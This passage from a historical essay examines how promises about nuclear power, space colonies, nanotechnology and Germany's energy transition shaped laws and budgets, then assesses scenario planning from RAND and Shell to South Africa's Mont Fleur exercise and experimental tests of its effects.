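Wright's approach answers much of the case against blueprints. A city can try an assembly for a year, compare the results with its neighbours', and drop it if it works badly, and residents supply the local knowledge that planners in Moscow lacked. But Wright deliberately chose successful cases, so we cannot infer from them how often such experiments work. Successful experiments can also be fragile. Porto Alegre's assemblies lost much of their influence after the party that introduced them lost the 2004 election.

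## Promised technologies and the rules made for them, 1945 to the 2000s

After 1945, scientists and officials in several democracies described technologies that barely existed and asked legislators for money, licences and favourable laws. Legislators could not try these technologies first, as a city can try a residents' assembly for a year, so they had to rely mostly on the descriptions. The people promoting a technology were often the only experts on it.

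Four of these promises are documented well enough to compare with the rules that followed. The comparison rarely proves that a promise caused a rule, but the dates can sometimes exclude that possibility.

### Nuclear power

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries with nuclear weapons give some of their uranium to a new international agency. The agency would use it in medicine, in farming and in power stations for regions short of electricity. The programme, which became known as Atoms for Peace, was also Cold War diplomacy, since the United States was rapidly building more bombs and wanted a more hopeful message.

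Strauss (1956), who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, brought Eisenhower's good wishes to the delegates who met in New York to settle the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency opened the next year. The evidence that Eisenhower's vision led to the agency is strong, because he both described it and ran the government that negotiated it. But the agency rarely distributed uranium, and it became best known for checking that nobody was diverting nuclear material to weapons. There was reason to check, as India showed in 1974 when it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

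Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act in August 1954 that let private companies own reactors. The act required the AEC both to help the new industry grow and to protect the public from it. About two weeks later, Lewis Strauss told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to famine, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives.

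Defenders of the nuclear industry have long argued that Strauss meant fusion, which the AEC was then studying in secret, not the fission reactors that companies later built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, makes a good case against this. Strauss's papers contain no sign that he had fusion in mind, and his staff's suggestions for the speech were about fission. A few days later, radio reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), and he repeated the prediction. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

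The power companies did not believe Strauss. Most of an electricity bill pays for power stations and wires, so even free fuel would not make electricity free. The president of one Ohio utility called the promise a myth for this reason, and the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion. Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, because a serious government body should not make predictions.

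Strauss's promise, the most famous in the history of nuclear power, had little to do with the law. He made it after the 1954 act, and he did not ask the government to pay for the future he described. The N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* reports that in June 1956 he attacked proposals in Congress for a large programme of government-financed reactors, saying that the country was not in a "kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union.

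Strauss wanted private companies to build the reactors, and the companies wanted protection from lawsuits. An AEC study of March 1957 estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that September, added $500 million from the government and capped victims' claims at the total of $560 million, about a twelfth of the property damage in the AEC's worst case. Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years, until insurers had more experience, but has kept renewing it with higher limits, most recently in 2024.

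The companies had said they would not build reactors without the liability cap, so their bargaining explains the cap better than any speech. Still, Congress probably would not have limited victims' claims for an industry from which it expected little. People who lived near a reactor bore the uninsured risk and could not refuse it.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and these two jobs conflicted more as companies ordered more reactors. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind its rules for emergency cooling. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress split the work partly because of distrust of the AEC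 and partly because, after the 1973 oil crisis, it wanted a single agency for research on every kind of energy. By then, nuclear power was also falling short of its economic promise. American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their first estimates.

### One technology, different national visions

Other countries made different rules despite similar promises. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim compared the United States with South Korea in *Containing the Atom* (2009), and introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" to explain the contrast. This is a widely shared, institutionally backed picture of a desirable future to be reached through technology. It differs from one person's vision because ministries, laws and schools keep it going after the people who first proposed it have left.

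According to Jasanoff and Kim, American officials presented the atom as a dangerous force that a responsible state would contain, so Americans argued mainly about safety and regulation. South Korean leaders presented it as a way for a poor country to become strong and independent. Jasanoff and Kim call this vision "atoms for development", and under it public debate focused much less on the risks.

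This helps explain how Americans could dismiss Strauss's prediction and still take for granted that their country needed a nuclear industry. The concept's weakness is that researchers usually infer an imaginary from speeches and policies, then use it to explain the same policies. South Korea also had little oil or coal of its own, and authoritarian governments until 1987. Either fact could explain much of its nuclear programme without any shared vision. Scholars have still found the term useful and applied it to many other technologies, including AI.

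### Space settlement

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, did not have the backing of a government ministry. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), published in the magazine *Physics Today*, he wrote that people could build pleasant, self-sufficient homes in space within two decades. Nearly all industry could leave Earth within a century, according to a passage quoted in The Public Domain Review's *Space Colony Art from the 1970s*. His article *Space Colonies* (1976), in *The Futurist*, described a first colony of 10,000 people, with hills and streams, that could be in orbit by 1990.

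The proposal included a technical design and a business plan. The colonists would build satellites that collected sunlight and beamed the power to Earth, and selling the power would pay off the cost of the colony. They would use lunar rock as raw material, because lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes only about a twentieth of the energy it takes on Earth. In 1975 admirers founded the L5 Society, named after a point in the Moon's orbit where a colony could keep its position.

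The plan depended on cheap launches. daviddarling.info's *L5 Society* notes that planners assumed the Space Shuttle would make launches much cheaper and would fly 60 times a year. In its busiest year, 1985, it flew nine times. *The Beginnings of the New Space Movement* (Michaud, 1985) records that by the mid-1970s NASA's budget, adjusted for inflation, had fallen to less than a third of its peak. NASA paid for some studies of O'Neill's idea, but Senator William Proxmire promised "not a penny for this nutty fantasy", and no construction programme followed.

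The L5 Society had more success in opposing a treaty. In 1979 United Nations negotiators finished the Moon Agreement, which declared the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind". Countries that joined would set up an international body to govern mining once it was about to become feasible. The agreement did not ban private companies, but it left their rights to a later negotiation, and O'Neill's proposed colony needed lunar rock.

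The society hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who had represented the Kennecott Copper Corporation in negotiations over the Law of the Sea, according to Multinational Monitor (1980). Mining companies disliked that treaty because it applied the same phrase to minerals on the seabed. In September 1979, Ratiner warned a House subcommittee against signing the Moon treaty (Ratiner 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*). At the end of October, the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote to the secretary of state to oppose the draft. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* reported that President Carter had ordered a second look. In July 1980, a State Department lawyer told senators that the United States would not sign before 1981, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980). Carter lost the election that November. The United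 States never signed, so the Senate never had to vote on ratification.

The National Space Society, which the L5 Society later merged into, counts this among the movement's best successes. The dates are consistent with that claim, because Ratiner testified before the senators wrote their letter and before Carter ordered the review. But the L5 Society had powerful allies. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space* describes newspaper advertisements in which United Technologies, an aerospace conglomerate, said the treaty would mean "socializing the moon". An officer of the American Astronautical Society had opposed the agreement in an editorial in August 1979, weeks before Ratiner testified. The Soviet Union did not sign either. In 1982 President Reagan rejected the Law of the Sea treaty, largely over its mining rules.

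The L5 Society probably helped to stop Carter from signing the treaty in 1979 or 1980, when he might have done so, but it is much harder to credit the group with the United States' refusal in the decades since. A small group of enthusiasts could help to block a treaty with some testimony and a good lawyer, while building the colony would have taken billions of dollars a year. O'Neill had hoped that space settlement would be a cooperative international programme, but his admirers' main political achievement was helping to defeat an international agreement. No company has yet mined the Moon, so nobody can say whether the society was right about the treaty's effects.

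### Nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler, an engineering student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was an early supporter of O'Neill's ideas. *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986) opens its chapter "O'Neill's Children" with a line from Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", machines about the size of a protein that would build almost anything molecule by molecule. An assembler could also build another assembler. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours. This doubling would make goods extremely cheap, but Drexler warned that runaway copies might also destroy the living world.

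*Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) traces how these ideas reached the federal budget. In 1992 Drexler told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore that manufacturing molecule by molecule would be cleaner and more efficient than any existing method. Gore was enthusiastic, but many chemists were not, and one critic called the subject "nanoreligion". Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, wanted money for ordinary research on very small particles and materials. The report from a workshop he organised in 1997 avoided Drexler's larger claims.

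The advocates changed their language as they got closer to Congress. In April 1998 President Clinton's science adviser, Neal Lane, described manufactured objects that might repair themselves, an idea McCray says came straight from Drexler. In January 2000 Clinton imagined the whole Library of Congress stored in a device the size of a sugar cube, and asked for nearly twice as much money for nanotechnology. Congress approved about $465 million that autumn for a National Nanotechnology Initiative. Federal spending in the field rose from $115 million in 1997 to almost $1 billion in 2004.

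McCray thinks the visions were an especially powerful reason for this, but much of his evidence points to other causes. Japan had pledged $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991, and American officials feared losing another industry. Physicists and chemists wanted to make up for years of flat budgets. A participant called lobbying by industry, especially semiconductor companies, a "critical factor". Senator Trent Lott liked the programme because it might bring laboratories to states like Mississippi. McCray shows that advocates used the vision and that legislators repeated it, but not that it changed their votes. The vision seems more likely to have affected how quickly the budget grew than whether there would be a programme.

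Drexler's vision then became a liability. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in a *Wired* article that self-copying machines might wreck whole ecosystems. McCray found no direct evidence that the article affected the vote that year, but researchers worried that the public would turn against nanotechnology as it had against genetically modified food. Drexler later accused the programme's leaders of dropping his goal because fear of its dangers might threaten their funding.

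The argument peaked in 2003 over the wording of a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) ordered a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was technically feasible and, if so, how soon it might work commercially. The final law, the U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, molecules form a structure by themselves, as they do when water freezes, and chemists already knew that it worked.

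Mark Modzelewski, whose industry group had backed the bill, explained the change by saying that real scientists, and ultimately Congress, had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The Foresight Institute reproduced his remarks in *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. Drexler co-founded the institute, so it was not a neutral source, but the words are Modzelewski's own. Legislators were less consistent than he suggested. The New Atlantis quotes members of both parties praising the 2003 legislation because it would let people build things atom by atom, a fair description of molecular manufacturing.

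The final act also ordered a study of safeguards for self-replicating machines, even though Congress had removed the question of whether Drexler's machines could work. These provisions are better evidence of his influence than the budget is. Few scientists in the federal programme were trying to build such machines, so the wording almost certainly came from the debate that Drexler and Joy had started. The act also required research on ethical and social effects, along with public discussions such as citizens' panels, which was unusual for a research law. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reports that possible effects on society had dominated the House debate.

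The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) examined the larger question anyway. It found that Drexler's calculations used accepted science but described tools that nobody could yet make. It concluded that no one could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient his proposed factories might become, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory. This was a fair way to treat an ambitious vision, but it came about six years after politicians had begun using a diluted version of that vision to raise money.

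According to McCray, the main commercial products of nanotechnology by 2005 were stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics. Regulators dealt with nanomaterials mostly under older laws on chemicals, food and workplaces.

### How promises become requirements

The sociology of expectations studies the effects that promises about technology have before anyone knows whether they are true. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar who helped found the field, described a common sequence in *Promising Technology* (1993). Researchers promise a result to get support. If funders accept the promise, they put it on an official agenda and give the researchers time and money. The promise then becomes a requirement, because the researchers have to deliver and their competitors feel they have to keep up.

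The nanotechnology budget followed this sequence closely. Roco's group cited Japanese and European spending as proof that the United States was behind, and after 2000 dozens of governments started programmes of their own. Each government could reasonably treat the others' spending as a sign that the technology mattered, even if none of them had independent evidence that it did. Advocates also described the technology as inevitable, a habit that *Small, but Determined* (Mody 2004) connects with the field's roots in futurism. If legislators believe a technology is certain to arrive, they have little left to discuss except which country will get it first.

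The sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested in 1990 that the people most confident in a technology are often those who depend on it but do not build it, such as managers and officials. The builders know its problems, and outsiders may distrust it. The reaction to Strauss's promise fits this fairly well. Utility executives, who knew what went into an electricity bill, rejected his claim, while a prize-winning science reporter at the *New York Times* expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric power could compete.

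Expectations research is better at explaining why people benefit from exaggerating than at identifying which promises are exaggerated. Some technologies have arrived roughly as promised. Computer chips, for example, kept improving for decades partly because the whole industry expected them to and planned its spending to match.

### Germany's energy transition

Germany is the best case for a long-range technological vision, although many of the vision's details were wrong. In *Energie-Wende*, Krause, Bossel and Müller-Reißmann (1980) set out how West Germany could have growth and prosperity without oil or uranium. They wrote it for the Öko-Institut, a research institute that came out of the movement against nuclear power. The title, which means "energy turn", became the usual German name for the policy change. Energy researchers later used the term "backcasting" for studies that start from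 a desired future and work backwards.

Readers could compare the plan with alternatives. Oesterwind, Renn and Voß (1980), who worked at a nuclear research centre, described a "hard" path of ever larger plants, including fast breeder reactors, and the alternative to it. The same year, a parliamentary commission published four possible energy paths, two of them without nuclear power.

The plan would surprise many of its present admirers. Morris (2013) points out in *Looking back at the Energiewende 1980* that the plan's most ambitious scenario got 44 per cent of the country's energy from renewable sources and 55 per cent from coal. The plan mentioned carbon dioxide only a few times, and its authors expected emissions to fall because the country would stop burning oil and gas. They also thought that West Germany's population might drop from about 60 million to either 37 million or 45 million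 by 2030. In 2024 Germany got about a fifth of its energy from renewables, about 15 per cent from coal and some 60 per cent from oil and gas.

The first major law, passed ten years after the book, required power companies to buy renewable electricity at a set price from 1991. In 2000, a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed the Renewable Energy Sources Act, which made the payments much more generous and guaranteed them for twenty years. The government also agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear plants. Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives in 2010, then reversed the decision after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022, but the next government kept them running until April 2023.

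The book probably gave the protest movement a programme that looked practical when it finally had a chance to govern, though it is difficult to claim a larger role for the book in these laws. It was written by people who had taken part in the protests, and their institute kept revising the plan. The Öko-Institut's *Energiewende 2020* (1996), written for the Green party, argued that Germany could close all its reactors that same year. Two years later the Greens were in government. But the protests were older than the book, and the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima did more to decide the timing. Conservative members of parliament also supported the 1991 law, partly to help the owners of small hydroelectric plants in Bavaria.

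The results are mixed. Renewables supplied about 6 per cent of Germany's electricity in 2000 and more than half in 2024. Greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were about 48 per cent below the 1990 level, though part of the fall came from the collapse of East German industry. Guaranteed German demand helped solar manufacturers expand, and the price of panels fell worldwide.

Supporters were not always frank about the cost. IÖW (1986), an environmental economics institute, compared estimates of how much a quick nuclear exit would raise electricity prices. One, co-written by Müller-Reißmann, gave a range of 2.2 to 5 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour. In 2004 the environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, said that support for renewables would cost a household about one euro a month, the price of a scoop of ice cream. By 2017 the renewables charge on electricity bills had reached 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour,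 or about 20 euros a month for a household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Households had to pay it, although many large factories got a discount. The government moved the cost to the federal budget in 2022.

Germany closed reactors before coal plants. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the closures after Fukushima had cost the country between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, mostly because more coal smoke caused more early deaths. *Energie-Wende* (1980) had ranked uranium as a worse problem than coal, and German policy kept to that ranking long after climate change had given people a strong reason to reconsider it. But successive governments changed the payments for renewable power many times and the nuclear closing dates three times. Few of the state plans that Popper and Scott criticised allowed for so much revision.

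| Promise | Rule or budget | Evidence that the promise mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Strong: Eisenhower proposed it and his government negotiated it |
| "Too cheap to meter", 1954 | Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | None: the act came first |
| O'Neill's colonies, 1974 | No US signature on the Moon Agreement | Moderate for the delay in 1979–80, weak after that |
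| Drexler's assemblers, 1986 | Nanotechnology budget, 2000 | Moderate: competition with Japan and industry lobbying also mattered |
| Drexler's assemblers, 1986 | Safety study in the 2003 act | Fairly strong: the wording has no other obvious source |
| *Energie-Wende*, 1980 | Renewables law and nuclear phase-out, 2000 | Moderate for the content, weak for the timing |

### Checking a vision before relying on it

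Armin Grunwald and other scholars of technology assessment have proposed examining such visions before governments act on them, which they call vision assessment. Grunwald divides it into three stages. Analysts first separate a vision's factual claims from its values and find out who is promoting it. Next they judge how well current knowledge supports each claim. Finally they present the results, along with other possible futures, to the people who must decide.

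In 1954, the method would have helped people see that Strauss's claim about electricity bills did not follow from his claim about fuel. It would have helped less with Drexler, because nobody knew whether assemblers could be built. But a legislator could still have learned that most of the research in the budget had little to do with them.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 that discussing remote possibilities can make them seem more likely. A writer begins with "if this becomes possible" and a page later treats it as a problem that society must solve now. He thought that speculation about distant forms of nanotechnology distracted from more immediate questions, such as the safety of the particles already on sale. This is a good reason to first check whether a claim is plausible, as the House bill would have done.

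Someone also has to assess these promises, preferably someone who does not stand to benefit from the funding. Roco's group both wrote the case for the nanotechnology programme and stood to run it. Congress once had its own analysts for such questions at the Office of Technology Assessment, but it stopped funding them in 1995, five years before it voted for the nanotechnology budget.

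## Scenario planning from RAND to Shell and South Africa, 1950s to 2026

Scenario planning starts earlier than Grunwald's vision assessment, which can begin only after somebody has published a promise. Before choosing a course, planners describe several different futures and ask how each option would turn out in each future. American military analysts developed the method in the 1950s, the oil company Shell made it famous, and in 1991 a group of South Africans used it to discuss what should follow apartheid. Because planners have to compare rival futures, the method ought to avoid one of the main faults of a single vision.

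### How the method works

According to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), most practitioners of scenario planning use a version with two axes. Suppose a port authority is considering a second container terminal, which would take ten years to build and last fifty. Its planners would work roughly as follows.

1. They state the decision and how far ahead they need to look.
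2. They list the forces that will affect it, and separate the fairly predictable ones, such as the ageing of the present cranes, from the uncertain ones.
3. They pick the two uncertain forces that matter most. Here these might be whether world trade grows and whether ships keep getting bigger.
4. They combine the two into four futures and write a plausible story for each, including the early signs that it is coming.
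5. They test every option in all four.

A full-sized terminal might be ideal if trade grows and ships get bigger, but ruinous if trade shrinks. Buying the land now and adding one berth at a time might be what planners call a robust option, one that does reasonably well in all four futures even if it isn't the best choice in any of them.

A port authority with a positive vision would instead describe the port it wants and work backwards from there, a method the Canadian energy researcher John Robinson named "backcasting" in 1982. If the port is to have no emissions in 2050, and cranes last fifteen years, it must stop buying diesel cranes by 2035. It will need a stronger electricity connection before then, and may have to apply for one now. Backcasting is good at showing that a distant goal requires an early decision, but it gives little help if the goal turns out to be wrong or trade collapses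 in 2040. Planners can combine the two methods by testing a backcast plan against several scenarios.

### Kahn, Wack and the oil shock

Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Nobody could learn from experience how a nuclear war between superpowers would go, so Kahn and his colleagues wrote accounts of how one might start and what might follow, and used them to compare weapons and strategies. Kahn called these accounts "scenarios", a word he borrowed from the film industry. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* discussed in detail how a country might fight a nuclear war and recover. A reviewer in *Scientific American* called it "a moral tract on mass murder" for this reason, but Kahn thought that refusing to imagine a war would not prevent one.

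Pierre Wack, a French planner at Royal Dutch/Shell, brought the method into business. In the early 1970s he noticed that several oil-producing countries were already earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to keep some oil in the ground and charge more for the rest. In 1972 he showed Shell's directors one group of scenarios in which the price rose sharply. In another group, the price stayed low only if several unlikely events, which Wack called miracles, happened at once. Arab producers cut their output in October 1973, and by January the price had roughly quadrupled.

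In the popular version, Shell saw the shock coming and overtook most of its rivals as a result. This story helped popularise scenario planning. By 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using the method, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

Wack himself claimed less success, writing in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that the early scenarios had interested managers but had left much of the company behaving as before. Kees van der Heijden, who later led Shell's scenario work, describes the refinery managers as an exception. They had already discussed what to do if demand stopped growing. When the crisis came, they moved money from new refineries to equipment that gets more petrol out of each barrel before most competitors did.

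Other parts of Shell made worse decisions. Its French subsidiary had ordered two of the largest tankers ever built, and went ahead with them after the shock. It took delivery in 1976 and scrapped both within about ten years. Around the end of 1973, Shell also bought half of an American nuclear reactor business and lost heavily on it. Like Wack, James Akins, an oil expert at the US State Department, saw the danger. He published a warning in April 1973 titled "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here".

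The scenarios probably helped some managers understand the crisis faster once it had begun. That benefit was useful but much smaller than in the legend, and nobody can separate the scenarios' effect from the talents of the people Shell had hired to think about the future.

### Mont Fleur

South Africa's government released Nelson Mandela in February 1990 and legalised his party, the African National Congress (ANC). Four years of negotiation followed before the first election in which everyone could vote. Large companies had been promoting scenarios there since the mid-1980s. Galer (2004), in *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, describes how Clem Sunter of the mining company Anglo American toured the country presenting two scenarios, the "High Road" and the "Low Road", to 230 audiences totalling at least 25,000 people. On the High Road, annual economic growth approached 10 per cent by the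 mid-1990s, whereas actual growth in 1995 was about 3 per cent. The High Road was so clearly preferable that the pair promoted a positive vision more than it tested options.

The Mont Fleur exercise began on the political left. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, had agreed to organise another conference on the economy but decided to try something different. He and his colleague Vincent Maphai gathered 22 politicians, trade unionists, academics and business people at a conference centre near Cape Town. Adam Kahane, from Shell's scenario team, ran the workshops. A German foundation and the Swiss development agency funded the exercise.

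Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) describes how the team started with 30 stories and discarded those that were implausible or inconsistent, including one in which the Chinese army helped to liberate the country. The team narrowed the list to nine stories, then to four, and arranged those four around three questions. A "no" to any of the questions led to failure.

| Scenario | Where it goes wrong | What follows | Whose hopes it challenged |
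|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | No negotiated settlement | Repression, stagnation, then talks again in worse conditions | Whites who wanted a deal with their allies only |
| Lame Duck | A slow transition, with vetoes for minorities | A weak coalition, and investors who wait | The ruling National Party, which wanted the vetoes |
| Icarus | A new government spends more than it can sustain | An economic crash | The left |
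| Flight of the Flamingos | Nowhere | Democracy, and growth that includes everyone | Nobody in particular |

The team published the scenarios in a newspaper in 1992, made a half-hour video, and presented them to more than fifty groups, including the ANC's executive. President F. W. de Klerk reportedly said, "I am not an Ostrich," and a preacher urged his congregation to be Flamingos.

Flight of the Flamingos is a positive vision, although the team insisted that none of its scenarios was a blueprint. It persuaded people largely by ruling out the alternatives. The participants could not agree on a solution, but they agreed that revolution, continued white rule, a constrained majority government and rapid redistribution would each fail. This was an achievement for a group that included both the Chamber of Mines and the Pan Africanist Congress, a movement to the left of the ANC. The Inkatha Freedom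 Party, an important opponent of the emerging settlement, did not take part, and Kahane thought its absence had weakened the project.

The design also had a less obvious flaw, which was that only one of the four futures was good. The team put ambitious public spending in Icarus, the scenario that ended in a crash, and offered no scenario in which a government spent heavily and succeeded. Some economists who advised the ANC proposed roughly that course in 1993. They may have been wrong, but someone who had learned about the choices from Mont Fleur would have taken them for supporters of Icarus.

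### Did Mont Fleur change economic policy?

After 1994 the ANC government controlled spending much more tightly than most people had expected. In 1996 it adopted the Growth, Employment and Redistribution (GEAR) plan, which aimed to cut the deficit and attract investment. Kahane (2010), in *Learning from Experience*, argues that Mont Fleur helped bring about this change and avert an economic disaster.

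He has some good evidence. Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, the ANC's leading economists, took part and presented Icarus to the party's leaders, most of whom assumed that they could simply redistribute the wealth of a rich country. When some leaders objected, Joe Slovo, chairman of the Communist Party, told them to take it seriously. Manuel later became finance minister, and Mboweni governor of the central bank. At his inaugural banquet in 1999, Mboweni assured bankers, "We are not Icarus". Manuel said in 2000 that there was no straight line from Mont Fleur to GEAR, but that "a fair amount" went back to Mont Fleur.

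Kahane also mentions that Derek Keys, de Klerk's finance minister, came to one of the workshops and offered to share a briefing he had just given the cabinet. He spent an evening talking to Manuel, a political opponent, about the government's figures. Manuel passed the briefing on to Mandela, who said it frightened him and convinced him that the negotiations had to move faster. Their conversation may be the most consequential thing that happened at Mont Fleur, but it had little to do with scenarios.

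Kahane makes his living by running such exercises, and there are several other explanations for the ANC's change of policy. Mandela said that conversations at the World Economic Forum in Davos early in 1992, before the team had finished, had turned him against nationalisation. The new government also inherited weak finances. Pearson, Pillay and Ledger, in *Financing the Future*, put net borrowing in 1992/93 at almost 9 per cent of national income, which would have worried most finance ministers even without the scenarios. Africa Is a Country's *The New South Africa's original 'State Capture'* (2018) puts most of the blame on secret talks between business and ANC leaders, and notes the conditions attached to an $850 million loan from the International Monetary Fund in 1993.

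Padayachee and van Niekerk, in *Shadows of Liberation*, find no credible evidence of a conspiracy. In their account, a small, inexperienced ANC economics team cut itself off from the party's members and lost the argument to a well-staffed treasury and central bank. They call scenario exercises key to big companies' efforts to talk the ANC out of nationalisation and redistribution, though they think those companies had less influence than some critics claim. Citing Manuel's biography, they connect GEAR with a scenario exercise by the insurer Old Mutual, not with Mont Fleur. Their interviews with Anglo American executives suggest that business had expected to concede more redistribution than the ANC asked for. If so, fear of the Icarus scenario may have made the ANC too cautious.

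Critics on the left go further. *The Future of White South Africa* (2014), a book review in Africa Is a Country, treats scenario planning as a way to make business-friendly assumptions seem normal. This criticism fits the corporate roadshows better than Mont Fleur, whose organisers had consulted the ANC and the Pan Africanist Congress about whom to invite. But it still applies to Mont Fleur, regardless of who took part, because the team presented Icarus as a matter of logic and so made a political choice about spending look like a fact about economics.

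The United Nations Development Programme later commissioned a history of the project, whose researchers said it could be called a spectacular success. But they relied mainly on interviews with participants, and Galer, a former scenario planner, still treated the project's influence as an open question in 2004. Mont Fleur probably gave Manuel and Mboweni a memorable way to argue for caution, but debt, the treasury and foreign investors would probably have pushed them toward it anyway. By 2002, when the scenarios end, South Africa had avoided both civil war and a crash, but official unemployment was about 30 per cent, so growth had not included everyone.

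### Testing scenarios on people

Stories like Shell's and Mont Fleur's are weak evidence for scenario planning in general. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that one success does not show that a method usually works. The European Environment Agency sought stronger evidence by commissioning a review of research that evaluated scenarios. The reviewers started with suggestions from experts, followed up references, and ended with 52 studies, though they did not claim to have found everything. Most of them came from RAND or its European branch, so they were unlikely to be hostile to the method.

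They found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims made about scenarios. Only one study had measured whether companies that used scenarios performed better. It covered water suppliers and computer consultancies in Britain and found that firms that used scenarios had higher profits, but successful firms may simply have more time and money for planning. No study had checked afterwards whether organisations that used scenarios chose more robust strategies.

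The review also gives reasons to doubt that scenarios prepare people for surprises. In 1999, an American commission examined 20 sets of national security scenarios and found that nearly all extended current worries. In another comparison of 22 scenario studies, only half included any sudden break with the past, and none of the studies built on computer models did. The staff of one Dutch planning project published their results despite having interpreted their two scenario axes in three incompatible ways.

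Experiments can isolate the effect of scenarios more cleanly. Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier ones, all with students. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident, but he had no control group. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek reported the opposite effect, with psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios being more confident than a control group in their forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenarios made students less susceptible to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same option is described as a gain or as a loss. The students also rated their own decisions as better, but this is much weaker evidence than a measured improvement in those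 decisions would be.

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts facing a real decision. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which had to choose freight investments such as roads, railways and port facilities for the next thirty years. The agencies invited shippers, carriers, planners and academics, and told them their advice would count.

Each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. The experts read their scenario at home, watched a video about it at the workshop and discussed what it would mean for the region. They then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and answered the original questions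 again. After lunch the groups presented their conclusions to one another, and everyone answered the questions a third time.

Many experts revised their judgments, but their average confidence barely changed. At a state transport department, 55 per cent of 343 judgments changed between the first questionnaire and the last, either in the advice or in the confidence behind it. The experts were "highly certain" of 158 judgments before the workshop and 157 after it. At a seaport, where the researchers used a finer scale, 69 per cent of 285 judgments changed, while average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. Scenarios therefore didn't correct overconfidence, although advocates say this is one of their main benefits.

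The morning sessions are more relevant to positive visions, because each expert had studied only one future by then. When experts at the seaport changed their judgment of an investment that their group had found useful, 63 per cent of the changes favoured it, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgments. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 per cent overall. The researchers had assigned the futures largely by lot, so experts had no reason to think theirs was the most likely, yet a few hours with it still changed their advice about the real investment. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because each expert's own vote helped to decide what counted as useful. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only about 36 per cent of their judgments, so scenarios may have the least effect on the people who most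 need to reconsider.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether using several scenarios makes people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, from building specific projects to setting money aside.

| Strategy | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build specific projects (least flexible) | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
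| 2. | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
| 3. | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| 4. Set money aside (most flexible) | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

This is the best evidence that comparing futures changes what people recommend, but half of the answers still favoured the least flexible strategy. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion with colleagues might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The researchers also tested the 351 pairs of answers as if they were independent, though they came from only 27 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A flexible plan is also not always better, since a region with failing bridges may need somebody to commit to repairing them.

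### How detail inflates probabilities

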